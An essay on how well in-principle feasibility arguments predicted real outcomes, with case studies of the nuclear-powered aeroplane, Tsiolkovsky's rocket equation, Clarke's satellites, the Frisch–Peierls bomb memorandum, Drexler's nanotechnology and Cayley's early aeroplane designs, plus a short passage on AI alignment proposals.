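# How well in-principle feasibility arguments for new technologies predicted what worked

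## What an in-principle feasibility argument claims and how to score it

An in-principle feasibility argument is an argument, made before anyone has built anything, that some design of a given kind can solve a given problem. Physicists, inventors and government committees have made such arguments for space rockets, aeroplanes, fusion reactors and artificial intelligence. The argument may rest on a calculation from known physics or on a mathematical proof that a solution exists somewhere. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, used the term exploratory engineering for one disciplined form, the analysis of designs that known physics allows but present tools cannot make. Governments and companies fund or dismiss whole fields partly because of these arguments, so it matters how often the arguments are right, and about what.

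"It could work in principle" can mean at least five things, so it is important to identify which one an argument claims. The American attempt to build a nuclear-powered aeroplane illustrates the differences unusually well.

### One aeroplane, five claims

In May 1946 the US Army Air Force hired the Fairchild company to study whether a reactor could power a military aircraft, freeing it from the range limits of chemical fuel. Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American reactor work, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a review. The resulting Lexington Report of September 1948 gave a strong probability to "some version of nuclear-powered flight", provided the country put enough money and competent people into it. The programme ended in March 1961. The US General Accounting Office, which audited it for Congress, put its cost at about $1,040 million. Turbojets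 had run on reactor heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and no prototype existed.

The weakest claim was that physics allows a jet engine to run on reactor heat, and the ground tests showed that it does. In General Electric's version, a compressor pushed air straight through the reactor, where the fuel elements heated it, and the hot air turned a turbine and left through a nozzle. Pratt & Whitney's version used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the air.

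A class claim is the stronger claim that at least one design in a class works, without specifying which. The Lexington sentence is a very clear example because "some version" doesn't identify a particular design.

A design claim is a claim that one particular design works as described. General Electric and the aircraft maker Convair planned to fly one such design, the X-6, in late 1956. The Air Force cancelled it in the spring of 1953, so the claim was left untested rather than refuted.

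A use claim is that the working device solves the practical problem it was meant for, at an acceptable cost. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could take off deep inside the United States, reach any target by a roundabout route, and return home. In his defence budget message of 28 March 1961, President Kennedy called the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and expected even a first experimental flight to cost at least another billion dollars.

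The last part is a forecast of the date, and this is where the enthusiasts' record is worst. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site where the engines ran, records that the Air Force insisted in 1947 that a demonstration flight was five years away. The Lexington group expected the work to take at least fifteen years and a billion dollars, and warned that guided missiles might have made the bomber obsolete by then. The Air Force quoted the group's sentence about "some version", while its opponents quoted the warnings. In December 1950, a Defense Department board recommended aiming for a subsonic aircraft by 1956 or 1957. By September 1955, General Electric had put the start of flight tests in the second half of 1960.

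The class claim may have come true. Russia's chief of the general staff announced that a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025 (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). Two MIT researchers have since worked out how the engine probably operates. If they are right, according to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), this was the first flight of a nuclear-powered aircraft, 77 years after the Lexington Report. The use claim has not yet come true. President Putin said his forces still had to find a way to use the missile, and an analyst told NPR that it was "not an impossible idea" but almost certainly a terrible one.

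So an argument can be right about the physics and the class and still mislead anyone who pays for a particular machine to be ready by a particular year. A single working design proves both the class claim and the claim about physics, but even ten failed designs don't disprove the class claim. Experience can therefore almost never refute a class claim that has no deadline. Someone scoring the Lexington sentence today would probably mark it right, though in 1961 they would have been tempted to mark it wrong.

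In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) judges how soon a technology will arrive by how much of it has been demonstrated. If the physics suggests that it will work but nobody has shown it in a laboratory, he considers it a long way off. An in-principle argument alone gets a technology only to this first stage. A technology that exists only as prototypes is still distant. Once people have deployed versions at scale and only evolutionary refinements remain, it may arrive fairly soon, though it may still go unsold because nobody wants it. By this measure, the nuclear aeroplane stopped in 1961 somewhere between the laboratory and the prototype.

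### The scoring rule

Scoring an old argument fairly requires recording what its author claimed, the premises behind the claim, what somebody later built and when, and which premise failed. The claim should be recorded in its original wording and matched to one of the five claims, so that success on one is not counted as success on another.

In *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft*, a status report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Cecil Ellis (1950) lists the Lexington group's premises for the nuclear aeroplane. The crew needed a radiation shield four feet thick, which would weigh 320,000 pounds around a reactor core four feet across. Fuel elements had to survive wall temperatures between about 1,830 and 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, depending on the coolant. The use claim also depended on nothing else doing the bomber's job sooner or more cheaply.

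The fourth entry is hard to fill in. GAO found that objectives changed often and decisions came late throughout, and doubted that such a complex project could reach its goal efficiently without more stability. A defender of the aeroplane can fairly say that no design had a proper trial. But the changes followed the importance that officials attached to the nuclear aeroplane, and that importance rose and fell in response to the ballistic missile programme, which had started at about the same time, and to continuing improvements in ordinary aircraft. The premise about rivals failed, while the premises about shields and materials remained undecided for a crewed aircraft.

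### Steps and routes

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that when critics judge a class claim before the outcome is known, they regularly underestimate its chances. They treat a technology as a conjunctive goal, which needs every one of several steps to succeed, then find a weak step and conclude that the technology will fail. He thinks most technological goals are disjunctive, meaning that only one of several routes has to work. A critic of the Wright brothers could have proved that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird and still have been wrong about human flight, because propellers, balloons, rockets and helicopters can all achieve it. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once because only one had to succeed.

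Real projects mix the two. Suppose a project has *n* steps, each step has *k* independent routes, and each route works with probability *p*. A step fails only if all its routes fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The project succeeds only if no step fails, so

P = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*n*

If the steps differ, P is the product of the brackets calculated for each step. Suppose there are five steps and each route has a 50% chance of working. With one route per step, P is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With three routes per step, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and P rises to about 51%. Two people who agree on how difficult each route is can therefore reach estimates that differ sixteenfold because one of them has thought of more routes.

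Ellis made almost exactly this argument for the aeroplane. He wrote that engineers could sketch "two or three promising approaches" to each unsolved problem, which suggested that solutions would turn up "in one way or another". He had grounds for this. Heat could be carried out of the core by fuel dissolved in a circulating liquid, liquid metal, a boiling fluid, compressed helium or plain air. The shield could also be designed in different ways, such as by placing part of it around the crew instead of the reactor. But the project also depended on the Air Force still wanting the bomber when it was ready, and nobody had an alternative if it did not.

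A premise that every route shares changes the sum. If it holds with probability *s*, and everything fails when it is false, the whole expression has to be multiplied by *s*. With *s* at 0.4, the 51% falls to about 21%. (The 50% for each route must then mean 50% given that the premise is true. That is usually what people estimate anyway, since they have not noticed the premise.) Adding routes helps less and less:

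| Routes per step | No shared premise | Shared premise, true with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 51% | 21% |
| 5 | 85% | 34% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 40% |

Ingenuity within the project cannot raise any figure in the right-hand column above 40%. Weaker dependence also makes the formula inaccurate. The true figure is lower than the formula's if routes tend to fail together, perhaps because they all need the same alloy, and higher if *steps* tend to succeed together because one good alloy solves several problems.

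Branwen accepts the pessimist's reasoning in two cases. Either a proof from thermodynamics or information theory rules out every route at once, or the project has a bottleneck, a step with only one plausible route (*k* = 1 in the formula). The project can never be more likely to succeed than that step. His example compares two ways of producing a heavily optimised human genome. Iterated embryo selection breeds "generations" in the laboratory by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and he thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for that. Writing a genome chemically from scratch can draw on many competing methods, so he bets on it even though embryo selection had a head start.

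The opposite mistake is to undercount the steps. Brooks's example is the Hyperloop, a proposal to send passenger capsules through a partly evacuated tube at close to the speed of sound. Arguably no single part is too hard. But the tube must stay straight and airtight for hundreds of kilometres, the capsules need their own life support, and the project also needs land rights, insurance and a way to rescue passengers from a stuck capsule. Brooks wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet listed all the problems. If a proposal has twenty steps, each with only one route and a 90% chance of success, its overall chance is 12%. The same proposal can attract both Branwen's critics, who set *k* too low, and Brooks's enthusiasts, who set *n* too low.

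Routes also cost money. Branwen notes that the Manhattan and Apollo projects could pursue theirs in parallel because money was not a constraint. The January 1961 budget proposed keeping only one of the aeroplane's two engine programmes, without specifying which. A route that nobody will fund adds little to the probability, and paying for every route may exceed the "bearable cost" in the use claim.

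### Forgotten failures and generous readings

Checking such estimates against history runs into two distortions, and the first is selection. Historians write about successful proposals, while most failed ones are forgotten. Suppose ten of a hundred proposals work, and historians remember nine of the ten successes but only nine of the ninety failures. The surviving list shows a success rate of 50%, when the true rate was 10%. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI, defends exploratory engineering with the early work on rockets and communications satellites. It concedes that these examples are selected and that the record might look much worse if failed attempts were included. Branwen's historical cases have the same weakness, since the Wrights, Edison, the bomb and the Moon landing all succeeded. Selection can also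 make the record look worse than it was, because people remember a billion-dollar failure more readily than a modest proposal that failed. Collecting more famous cases corrects neither bias. Measured success rates for plants, drugs and forecasts are better evidence than anecdotes because they come from samples chosen without regard to outcome.

Famous cases are still worth taking apart, because they can show *how* an argument fails even when they cannot show how often.

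The second distortion is hindsight, which makes vague claims look precise. The Burevestnik vindicates the Lexington Report on its literal wording. But by Ellis's account, the arrangements that most interested the Lexington group were a crewed aircraft and a scheme in which one aircraft tows another on a cable more than half a mile long. A missile has no crew to shield, and shielding the crew had dominated the whole design. The phrase "some version" was loose enough to include a machine that settles little of what the Air Force was paying to find out. Scorers can guard against this by writing down the claim, its premises and any date in the author's own words, and by deciding what would count as success before looking at what happened.

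### Proposals for safe AI

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An architectural alignment proposal is a plan to make AI safe through how the system is structured or trained, rather than by correcting its behaviour afterwards. Most proposals still exist only on paper, and many are essentially class claims, meaning claims that some system of the proposed kind would be both safe and useful.

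They have to be judged in that state because a developer chooses an architecture before training begins, and changing it later can mean starting again. The guarantee also matters most for systems more capable than any now available to test, so waiting for the outcome would mean running the risk that the proposal is supposed to remove. The odds in the table above cannot be applied directly, because an aeroplane needs only one design that flies, whereas a safe system has to avoid every serious failure.

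## Calculations from known physics: rockets, satellites and the atomic bomb

Known physics can sometimes show that some design in a class of machines will work, decades before anyone builds one. A short calculation may be enough if the laws are well tested and physicists have already measured the few numbers it needs. Rockets, communication satellites and the atomic bomb are the best-known successes. The people who made these calculations also got numbers or details wrong, sometimes badly, so the cases show how much error such an argument can contain and still reach the right conclusion.

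### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in Kaluga, Russia, wanted to lift instruments and people above the atmosphere. He began *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) by rejecting balloons and cannons. A small balloon carrying one kilogram to 27 kilometres would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper. A cannon 300 metres tall could fire a shell to 300 kilometres, but everything inside the shell would weigh about a thousand times its normal weight during firing. A rocket carries its own fuel and can accelerate gently.

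A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Suppose it has mass *m* and expels a small mass of gas, *dm*, at a speed *c* relative to itself. The gas carries away momentum *c dm*, so the rocket gains the same amount in the other direction:

*m dv* = *c dm*

The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each kilogram of gas adds more speed than the one before. Adding up the gains from the full mass *m*₀ to the empty mass *m*₁ gives the rocket equation:

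Δ*v* = *c* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or equivalently *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(Δ*v*/*c*)

Δ*v* is the total speed the rocket can gain in empty space, and *m*₀/*m*₁ is its mass ratio. The rocket's size and the rate at which it burns fuel don't matter. But the required mass ratio grows exponentially with Δ*v*, so doubling the required speed squares the ratio.

A rocket needs a speed of about 7.8 km/s to stay in a low orbit, and gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the total to about 9.4 km/s. A good engine burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen expels its exhaust at about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much with propellant as without it. Propellant then makes up 88% of the weight, which leaves 12% for the tanks, engines and payload. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, which is more typical of powder, the ratio is about 110, which leaves less than 1%, too little for any tanks and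 engines that can be built.

Tsiolkovsky's figure for exhaust speed was too high. He took the heat released when hydrogen and oxygen form a kilogram of water, assumed that all of it became motion, and got 5.7 km/s. His 1903 text, reprinted in *Selected Works* (2006), has a table in which propellant weighing three times as much as the vehicle gives it a speed of 7.9 km/s, almost enough for orbit. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, the vehicle needs five times its weight in propellant to go that fast, which makes for a much bigger rocket, but still one that somebody could imagine building.

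Tsiolkovsky also calculated the effect of gravity. A rocket whose thrust only equalled its weight would hover, and with propellant six times the weight of the vehicle, it would stay up for nearly 19 minutes and then fall "like a stone". A much stronger engine, accelerating everything on board at ten times normal gravity, would lose only a tenth of the speed it could reach without gravity. Tsiolkovsky suggested immersing the passengers in liquid to protect them from the acceleration.

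### Staging and powder

The standard remedy for a bad mass ratio is staging, in which the rocket drops empty tanks and engines on the way up so that it doesn't have to keep accelerating them. The table below shows how much this helps, assuming that the empty shell of each stage is 10% of that stage's own mass and that each stage adds the same speed, for a total of 9.4 km/s. It lists the payload as a share of launch mass.

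| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio in one stage | Payload, one stage | Payload, two stages | Payload, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 km/s | 110 | none | none | 0.2% |
| 2.4 km/s | 50 | none | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 2% | 7% | 8% |

Epoch AI credits Tsiolkovsky with showing that liquid fuels could escape Earth's gravity while solid fuels such as gunpowder would fall short. In the table, this holds for single-stage rockets, but with three stages even a rocket with an exhaust velocity of 2 km/s reaches orbit, though with a very small payload. Real rockets show a similar pattern, with payloads that the National Space Society puts at between 0.2% of total mass for solid-fuelled rockets and 6% for liquid-fuelled ones. The equation therefore ruled out the single-stage powder rocket that most people had in mind, but not powder rockets in general.

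Robert Goddard, an American physicist, tested ordinary powder rockets and reported in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919) that they expelled their gas at about 1,000 feet (0.3 km) per second and turned only 2% of the powder's heat into motion. At that exhaust speed, a single-stage rocket would have to weigh about 25 trillion times as much fueled as empty to reach orbit. He then fired dense smokeless powder in steel chambers with smooth, tapered nozzles, and got just under 8,000 feet (2.4 km) per second. Bad nozzles had caused much of the trouble with powder rockets. He calculated that an efficient powder rocket, built in stages, could send a small mass clear of Earth's gravity.

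Goddard was right about rockets in general, but his confidence in his own untested design was premature. To avoid carrying a heavy steel chamber for every charge, he proposed feeding successive cartridges into one small chamber, much like a rapid-fire gun. He called this mechanism and the staging principle "self-evidently operative" and saw no need to test them before publishing. He was still developing the multiple-charge rocket in 1921, but the rocket he launched on 16 March 1926 was the first to burn liquid fuel, and it rose 41 feet.

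### What the critics assumed

On 13 January 1920 the *New York Times* published an editorial about Goddard titled "A Severe Strain on Credulity". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the writer thought a rocket would "need to have something better than a vacuum against which to react", and wrote that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools".

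The argument wrongly assumes that a rocket pushes against the air. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and air does not appear in the derivation above. Goddard had also fired his chambers in a vacuum and found recoil speeds close to those in air. He had reported these results in the publication that set off the controversy. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. In the correction, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Greatest Newspaper Correction Ever Written*, the newspaper acknowledged that further work had "confirmed the findings of Isaac Newton in the 17th Century".

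A writer named Morrell raised more interesting objections in the *Graphic*, a London magazine, in November 1920. He thought that air friction would make the rocket red-hot for most of the first hundred miles and eventually burn it up. In *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921), Goddard replied that this would happen if the rocket flew at full speed through air as dense as at sea level. In his flight plan, the rocket stayed below 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles, where most of the air is, and didn't reach 6.4 miles per second until it was above 700 miles. Morrell also doubted that instruments could survive the fall back. Goddard answered that they would start falling from rest, so a small parachute would be enough.

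Morrell's physics was reasonable, but he found that one way of flying a rocket failed and rejected all the others too. He overlooked the option of going slowly at first. Gwern Branwen attributes this kind of mistake to critics of new technology in general.

### Clarke's relay stations

Once rockets could reach orbit, a satellite's behaviour followed from Newton's law of gravity. In *Wireless World* (October 1945), the British writer Arthur C. Clarke used it to propose a worldwide radio and television service. A satellite at distance *r* from the centre of the Earth completes a circuit in

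*T* = 2π√(*r*³/*GM*)

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Earth's mass. Just above the atmosphere *T* is about 90 minutes. At a radius of 42,000 kilometres it is 24 hours, so a satellite above the equator keeps pace with the turning Earth and stays fixed in the sky. Clarke saw that an aerial on the ground could therefore point at one spot for good, and that three satellites would cover almost the whole globe.

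His radio calculations were just as simple. A plain aerial in that orbit would have to radiate 94 kilowatts to give the standard signal strength. A dish concentrating the beam on the Earth would cut this about eightyfold, to 1.2 kilowatts. London's television service needed about 3 kilowatts to cover an area less than fifty miles in radius. Sunlight could supply the power, since each square metre in space receives 1.35 kilowatts. He calculated that the Earth's shadow would never interrupt it for much more than an hour a day.

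Clarke himself pointed out in 1945 that there was still no direct evidence for one of his premises, that radio waves of the right frequencies could pass from the ground into space. He suggested testing this with leftover German V-2 rockets or by listening for echoes from the Moon. US Army engineers picked up such echoes in January 1946.

Clarke's geometry has held up better than the details of his proposal. He imagined stations with living quarters and laboratories, whose crews would be relieved by a regular rocket service. He suggested that mirrors might drive a low-pressure steam engine, though he allowed that sunlight might be turned into electricity more directly. He also thought it unlikely that the world would have to wait twenty years for atomic-powered rockets. These details don't weaken his main claim, because an uncrewed relay with solar cells is easier to build than the station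 he described.

Clarke was less accurate about what satellites would replace. He thought it "hardly worth while" to put much effort into long-distance relay chains on the ground. Satellites did become a large industry, so he was broadly right about their use, but undersea cables now carry nearly all intercontinental data. How far ahead he was also depends on which claim is counted. Epoch AI puts the gap at about 19 years, which is roughly how long it took to get a working satellite into the 24-hour orbit. In a later article in American Heritage, Clarke wrote that his idea was first realised in December 1958, when President Eisenhower broadcast by satellite. That satellite flew in a low orbit and did not use Clarke's arrangement.

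### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a short paper for the British government arguing that an atomic bomb was possible. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of 77.

Earlier physicists had given good reasons why an atomic bomb could not work. More than 99% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to continue in a plain block of the metal. Slowing the neutrons down with water would make them more effective at splitting uranium atoms, but a reaction with slow neutrons builds up so slowly that the bomb would blow itself apart with little more force than ordinary explosives. Frisch and Peierls accepted both arguments but pointed out that neither applied to fast neutrons in nearly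 pure uranium-235, the rare isotope.

They then asked how much of it a bomb would need. Each fission releases more than two neutrons, but neutrons also escape through the surface. In a small sphere too many escape and the reaction dies. The critical mass is the smallest mass in which new neutrons make up for the losses. Frisch and Peierls calculated it in four steps:

1. They assumed that a uranium-235 nucleus presents a target of 10 barns to a fast neutron, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres.
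2. In metal with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before causing a fission.
3. The critical radius came to 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
4. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is 46 kilograms. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces Frisch and Peierls's underestimate to the value they used for the fission cross-section, the effective target size of a nucleus. The modern value is about 1.2 barns. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement that counted every kind of collision in natural uranium, not only fissions. In their model the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so correcting this number alone would have raised their answer more than five hundredfold.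 Other errors partly offset this one, because they also neglected scattering, which keeps neutrons inside the sphere for longer, and assumed too low a density for the metal.

The conclusion that a bomb was possible was still correct, because it did not depend on the critical mass being as small as 600 grams. A 46-kilogram sphere of uranium has a radius of less than 9 centimetres, and an aeroplane can easily carry it. The critical mass would have had to be far larger still to rule out a bomb. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Cameron Reed, a historian of the bomb's physics, calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the error.

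In the memorandum, the physicists predicted that a 4.7-kilogram sphere would release energy equivalent to about 10,000 tons of TNT. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds that this was within about a factor of two of the yields of both wartime bombs. The agreement owes a lot to luck, because a bare sphere of that mass wouldn't have exploded.

Other people soon noticed the main mistake. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, remembered an American measurement that implied a cross-section of only about 0.4 barns. He suspected that this was too low, since the nucleus itself has a cross-section of about 1.7 barns, and he set up experiments in Liverpool to check. By the summer of 1941, the British government's MAUD committee gave 9 kilograms as its "most likely" estimate of the critical mass and 43 as its "pessimistic" one. An American committee gave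 a range of 2 to 100 kilograms that November. Los Alamos started work in 1943 with an estimate of about 60 kilograms. These estimates varied widely, but none of them would have made the bomb too heavy to carry.

In Germany, however, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb varied too widely to show whether one was feasible. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, gave figures on different occasions from ten kilograms, which would make a bomb practical, to several tons, which would make it hopeless. When he heard about Hiroshima, he couldn't believe that the Americans had obtained the two tons he thought they needed.

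The error mattered much more for the factory. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes would produce 100 grams of highly enriched uranium a day. That is enough for a critical mass every six days if the critical mass is 600 grams, but only every fifteen months if it is 46 kilograms. They also named thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes between a hot and a cold surface, as the only method that could cope with the amounts required. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge that did the final enrichment instead used electromagnets, one of several routes the Manhattan Project pursued at once.

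### Exploratory engineering and its margins

Eric Drexler cites Tsiolkovsky as a forerunner of exploratory engineering, which he describes as studying "the timeless implications of known physical law". Its central rule is to leave wide safety margins. An ordinary engineer can build a prototype, see where it breaks and trim the excess, but someone analysing a machine that nobody can build yet can't test it, so the design has to work even if many of the numbers are badly wrong. These margins reduce the design's performance. The analysis therefore sets a lower limit on what is possible and doesn't predict what anyone will build.

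Rocket designs can differ greatly in their margin for error. If the shell makes up 10% of each stage's mass, a single-stage rocket needs an exhaust speed of at least 4.1 km/s to reach orbit, even with no payload. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed only about 8% higher, so a slightly heavier tank would keep the rocket from reaching orbit. Nobody has yet flown a single-stage rocket from the ground to orbit. With three stages, the minimum drops to about 1.4 km/s and the same fuel provides three times that, so an exploratory engineer would favor the three-stage rocket.

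Drexler applied the method to molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build products by guiding reactive molecules into place, controlling where each atom goes. He introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Whether this class of technology is feasible remains unsettled.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked Drexler's proposal for molecule-building machines in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the structures that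 build proteins in living cells, join molecules in a precise order without them. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and cannot make steel or silicon, and asked what chemistry would replace it. Drexler said that his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, and would bring reactive molecules together mechanically.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was refuting a design Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's question about the chemistry was harder to answer. A ribosome proves that *some* molecular machine can build things precisely, but not that a dry, rigid machine can do so with a useful range of materials and few enough errors. Every version of the proposal may share the premise that such a machine can.

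The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the question for Congress in 2006. Their committee accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that real ones would achieve. It favoured funding experiments that linked the models to laboratory work. This seems about right, because critics had found no fatal objection to the physics but nobody had measured the crucial quantities.

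Researchers have since made progress on narrower tasks. Physicists in Sydney use scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose tips can work on a surface atom by atom, to position phosphorus in silicon for experimental quantum processors. Biochemists design proteins that fold into chosen shapes. Both are forms of atomically precise construction, but neither is the general-purpose factory that Drexler described. In July 2026 Epoch AI still treated molecular nanotechnology as a future technology whose difficulty hardly anyone had tried to estimate.

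In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that little in Drexler's *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but that the analysis "says little about how fast we will acquire these capacities". He guessed that 27 years of work had covered 10–30% of the distance, leaving one to three centuries to go. Drexler expected nanotechnology to arrive much sooner, but the only argument Hanson found for this was how fast nanotechnology could make things once it was developed. One commenter replied that advanced machine intelligence might shorten the wait.

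An Epoch AI essay proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the abilities and number of AI workers, and estimate how long those workers would need to develop it. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Damon Binder's analysis of energy production after human-level AI, in which he designs a minimal solar power system and finds that it could double in size within weeks.

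To counter the claim that exploratory engineering never works, the essay cites Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, published 41 years before one first reached space, and Clarke's work on satellites. These two successes refute "never", but they can't show how often the method works because, as the essay acknowledges, they were hand-picked. Both also relied on physics that was already centuries old and had unusually few unknowns. Drexler's proposal depends on reaction rates and error rates that nobody had measured when he made it. That puts it closer to Frisch and Peierls's atomic bomb calculation, which used a guessed cross-section, except that James Chadwick could check their number within a year or two and nobody could check Drexler's that quickly.

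### What the calculations leave out

Every calculation in this section covers only a few quantities. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives a rocket's speed from its exhaust speed and two masses. It doesn't cover how to keep the combustion chamber from melting, and he could only suggest circulating liquid metal around the chamber or lining it with carbon. He also thought that steering might be beyond any human pilot and require automatic controls. In the 1903 text, he estimated that there remained "a hundred times more to do than I have already done", which he changed to a thousand times in a later revision.

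A correct calculation does not ensure that anyone will act on it. Few people outside Russia read Tsiolkovsky until after his death, and Goddard had to work out much of the same theory again. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum went from the head of the Birmingham physics department to a government adviser on air warfare and led to a committee, as Reed (2025) describes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. It prompted action largely because Britain was at war and its government had reason to fear that Germany might build the bomb first; the quality of the physics had little to do with the difference.

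The Lawson criteria define how hot and dense a fusion fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it takes to heat, but they don't include a way to keep the fuel in that condition. A non-constructive mathematical proof can leave out even more, because it doesn't have to describe any design.

The unsolved part of building the atomic bomb was producing the material for it. In October 1941, James Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction "if pure ²³⁵U could be made available". The Manhattan Project later spent most of its roughly two billion dollars on the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium.

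## Powered flight: a sound class of design and the missing problem of control

Sir George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, published a sound argument for the aeroplane in 1809, 94 years before one took off with a pilot on board. His calculation dealt with lift and power and, like the rocket equation, covered only part of the problem. Cayley wrongly believed he had already solved the rest, which was how to balance and steer the machine.

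### Cayley's fixed wing

A bird gets both lift and thrust from flapping its wings, and most early inventors tried to copy this. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits Cayley with separating the two, so that a fixed wing provides the lift and something else provides the thrust. He had the idea by 1799, when he engraved a diagram of the forces on a small disc. The disc is now in London's Science Museum, according to Aerosociety Heritage's *George Cayley*.

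In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) he worked through an example. A machine weighing 200 pounds, passenger included, has 200 square feet of wing tilted at 6 degrees to its path. From air-resistance experiments and the flight of rooks, Cayley estimated that each square foot would carry a pound at 35 feet per second. The air presses at right angles to the wing, so the tilt directs a little of the force backward:

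drag = 200 × tan 6° ≈ 21 pounds

A steady pull of 21 pounds would therefore keep 200 pounds in the air. Power is force times speed, so the machine needs 21 × 35 = 735 foot-pounds per second, or about 1.3 horsepower.

No engine of the time was light enough. Cayley thought a steam engine with thin tubes in place of a boiler might weigh 163 pounds per horsepower, including coal and water for an hour. At that rate, the engine for his example would weigh about 220 pounds, more than the whole machine and its passenger. He had more hope for engines that burned oil or gas inside the cylinder, which he put at about 50 pounds per horsepower before fuel. His estimate of the power needed also left out the drag of everything except the wing. The Wright brothers' first design for a powered machine allowed 75 pounds of total weight per horsepower, about half the weight that Cayley's figures imply. But an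 error of a factor of two didn't matter much, because engines came to produce about ten times as much power for their weight.

Some of Cayley's evidence was false. He believed a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had proved that a man could fly by muscle power, because reports described Degen ascending with strapped-on wings but left out the balloon that carried most of his weight.

Cayley was right about the class of design. He also predicted that families and their goods would travel by air more safely than by sea, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. He expected this to happen "soon", and it eventually did, at higher speeds than he predicted.

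Cayley had also thought about balance. In his second paper, of February 1810, he recommended setting the wings in a shallow V, now called dihedral. If the machine rolls to one side, the lower wing becomes more level and gains lift while the higher wing loses it, so the machine rolls back. A movable tail would steer it up, down and sideways. He had tried this on gliders, one of which had 300 square feet of surface and sometimes carried a running man several yards. He wrote that the steering and steadiness were "perfectly proved" and that only the means of propulsion remained untried.

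### Flapping wings and lifting screws

Birds prove that flapping flight is possible at their size, but Cayley saw why it might not work for a larger machine. A small wing beats so fast that the bird is still rising from one stroke when the next begins. A large wing takes longer to come back up, and meanwhile the machine sinks further than the next stroke can lift it. In his third paper he suggested ways round this, such as two sets of wings beating in turn, but he expected large craft to rely on a fixed surface.

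Octave Chanute, a retired American engineer, compared the rival classes numerically in the *Conclusion* to his survey *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). For each class, he estimated how much weight one horsepower could hold up and what share of that weight would be left for the engine in a machine carrying one man. Multiplying the two gives the most the engine could weigh per horsepower for a machine of that class to fly.

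| Class | Weight held up per horsepower | Share left for the engine | Heaviest usable engine, per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws (helicopters) | 45 lb | 1/3 | 15 lb |
| Flapping wings | 100 lb | 1/4 | 25 lb |
| Fixed wings | 100 lb | 1/2 | 50 lb |

Flapping wings do as well as fixed wings in the first column, but the strain on them reverses with every stroke, so their structure has to take up more of the weight. The 100-pound figure was itself generous, since it rested partly on a guess about pigeons, and flapping toys had managed only 6 to 20 pounds.

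By 1894 the lightest steam engines weighed 8 to 11 pounds per horsepower, which was light enough in principle for fixed-wing aircraft, helicopters and flapping machines. Chanute's table could therefore be used to rank the three classes but not to rule any out. Fixed-wing aircraft did come first, and practical helicopters followed around 1940. In 2010 the University of Toronto's human-powered *Snowbird* flapped along for 19 seconds after a car towed it into the air, which showed that a flapping machine can carry a person. But after two centuries of attempts, nobody has built a useful one.

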